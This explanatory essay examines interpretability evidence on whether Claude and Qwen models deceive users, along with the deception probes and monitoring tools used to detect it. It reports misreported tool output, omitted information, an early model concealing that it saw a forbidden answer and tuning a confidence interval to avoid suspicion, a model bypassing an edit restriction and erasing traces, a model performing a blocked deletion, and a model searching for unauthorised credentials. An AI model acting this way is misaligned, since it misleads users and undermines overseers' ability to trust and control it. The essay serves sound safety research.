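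This model clearly encoded the truth, since the correct answer appeared several times in its reasoning. But nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone. Its final reply included the step that gives 24 just before the 48, which a deceiver would probably have left out. The shop assistant could fail in the same way if training had often rewarded it for saying "ten hours": it could read six hours on the product sheet and still say ten, whatever the buyer believed.

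### A changed tool result

Claude Opus 4.6 also misreported the output of a software tool. In one test, the tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. An initial analysis found that features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, one path through the network carried the tool's real output, 492, and another carried the earlier 491. The model's encoding of 492 pushed the report towards honesty, but the path carrying 491 had more influence. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from the earlier calculation and not from intentional deception.

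However, features for deception and incorrect information became active on the tokens after "491". The activation oracle described the assistant at those tokens as "about to complete a deceptive response". Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, to see what it expected a user to say. Some of these messages asked whether the assistant was sure about the output. Anthropic thinks the model recognised, after the fact, that its report was false.

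A deception probe that averages its scores over a whole reply, like the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, might have flagged this report because of tokens that came after the false number and so could not have caused it. The simulated messages are the closest thing here to evidence about the listener's belief, but they are weak evidence because users also ask "Are you sure?" after true answers, and Anthropic reports no comparison with accurate reports. If the messages reflect a prediction about the user, the prediction was that the user would doubt the report, which would be an odd reason to give a false one.

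### Leaving out planted news

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, misled a simulated user by leaving out information. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how testers told the model that the user would not see its search results, then planted false reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, amid a scandal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model replied that interpretability research had been "progressing in some interesting ways" and did not mention the reports.

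Anthropic's innocent explanation is that it trains its models to ignore prompt injections, which are text planted in documents or search results to manipulate a model. A feature for prompt injections was active on the fake reports, and one for ignoring them was active before and during the reply. But a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, followed by one for fake explanations. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly identified the planted text but also represented its silence about it as concealment or deception. The same pattern appeared in other training transcripts, including one where the planted text only told the model to write in capital letters.

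Since the reports were false, leaving them out could have misled the user only about what the search had found, not about Anthropic. When Anthropic had the model write 30 analyses of the conversation, 12 mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This suggests that the model can recognise the problem when it analyses the transcript, but it doesn't show that the model represented the user's belief while replying.

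The features' names also need some caution. In the same model, a feature for fraud and deception activated when a user asked the model to role-play in a harmless customer-service exercise. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model represented the role-play as deceptive, but the feature may respond to any kind of pretending. If so, playing a shop assistant with a human name and a friendly personality might activate it even before the conversation turns to a battery.

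### An answer made to look less suspicious

The closest case to the full three-part pattern involves an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened the confidence interval, the range it gave for the true value, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

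No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic considers the search an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. While the model was choosing the interval, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were also active. An activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, produced the text "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

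The submitted number was correct, so a truth probe should not have flagged it. The reader's false belief would have been about how the model obtained the number. There is good evidence that the model encoded how it had really obtained it, and some evidence that it represented what a reader would conclude from a very narrow interval. It is hard to see why the model would have widened the interval except to influence that conclusion. But the strongest evidence is in the written reasoning, which anyone with the transcript could have read. Anthropic did not report testing whether changing the representation of the reader's suspicion also changed the interval.

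Anthropic has not observed this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model. In another session, an early version bypassed a restriction on editing files and then removed the traces. According to a comment in its code, it removed them to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. That innocent explanation is less convincing because features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up.

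### Activations described in words

For later models, Anthropic has relied more on natural language autoencoders. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one part of such an autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both parts for how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

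In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a user asked about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder. Claude Mythos 5 described the image in detail as if it could see it. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly characterised this content as fabricated. If they are right, the model was not simply mistaken about having an image. But Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details and don't, on their own, establish that a model is reasoning about a concept or acting on it.

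The natural language autoencoder also produced possible evidence that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, represented a reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a transcript in which it was checking expenses and noticed that adding two charges would count the same receipt twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. At the tokens where the model planned the note, the autoencoder's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader.

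This is at most a guess about whether a reader would mind, not a belief about what the reader would take to be true. The model may also have planned to add the note and failed to do so. The analysis used activations from an earlier training version of Claude Opus 5, not the released version.

In another transcript, the model carried out a deletion that a policy had blocked. The same tool's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved the deletion, though the user had not. Anthropic calls this a hallucinated approval. If the model had then told the user that it had permission, the statement would have been false but not a lie.

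### Which causes did Anthropic trace?

| What the model did | Was the truth encoded? | Evidence about the listener's belief | Cause that Anthropic traced inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out 24 and answered 48 | Yes | None | A memorised wrong answer |
| Reported the tool's 492 as 491 | Yes | Simulated users who had doubts | An earlier calculation |
| Left out planted news | Yes | Later analyses that mention deception | None |
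| Hid that it had seen the answer | Yes | Signs of avoiding suspicion | None |
| Described a missing image | Probably | None | None |
| Left out the note about a receipt | Yes | A guess about a grader's leniency | None |

Anthropic traced the cause of the false answer in only two of these cases, and in both the cause was unrelated to what the user believed. In the others, Anthropic found features or descriptions that were consistent with deception but did not test whether they influenced the output.

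An experiment on Claude Mythos Preview shows why such a test is necessary. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was associated with this behaviour. Anthropic found that strengthening the feature reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue, so the feature did not simply drive the search. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model did its task in the ordinary way.

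Anthropic thinks that such features represent both the forbidden act and the idea that it is wrong. They may make the act more likely at low strength and lead to a refusal at high strength. A deception feature that is active during a false report could therefore be making the model less likely to deceive, much as the signal that Pandey studied seems to help models resist a user's errors.

### Political facts that models withhold

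Anyone can inspect the internals of the Chinese models whose weights are public. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 politically sensitive questions. One question was how policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions, and the larger model's answer was that the Chinese government had always protected and promoted them. The models occasionally answered such questions correctly, which suggests that they contained the relevant facts.

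To measure how much information the models contained, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from a model without this censorship. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 26% of these facts. After fine-tuning that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning data did not cover the sensitive topics, so the model must already have contained the additional facts.

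The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen3 models judged its accuracy almost as well as the uncensored model did. But when they asked the smaller model whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that models detect lies better when the question isn't about themselves.

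Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. These probes detected false political answers nearly as well as the model's own judgement in the smaller model, but did worse in the larger one. The researchers see this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. The probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues also worked on such topics. Together with the recovered facts, these results are fairly strong evidence for the first part of the pattern.

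The study did not examine what the models represented about the user's beliefs, so there is no comparable evidence for the second part. The false answers may be a trained response to certain topics. Training on ordinary chat data and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made the answers more truthful. The researchers suggest that some of their methods work by disrupting the models' ability to hide information, not by making them more honest. Varying whether users already know the facts, as in the experiment with four buyers, could test whether the models aim to influence what the user believes.

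*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek with its written reasoning on 646 politically sensitive topics. In 11.1% of the valid responses, the answer contained none of the relevant keywords that had appeared in the reasoning. The study describes key elements as "strategically excluded", but counting keywords cannot show why they are missing. A short or vague answer might leave them out too. Any strategy behind the omissions may belong to the people who trained the model.
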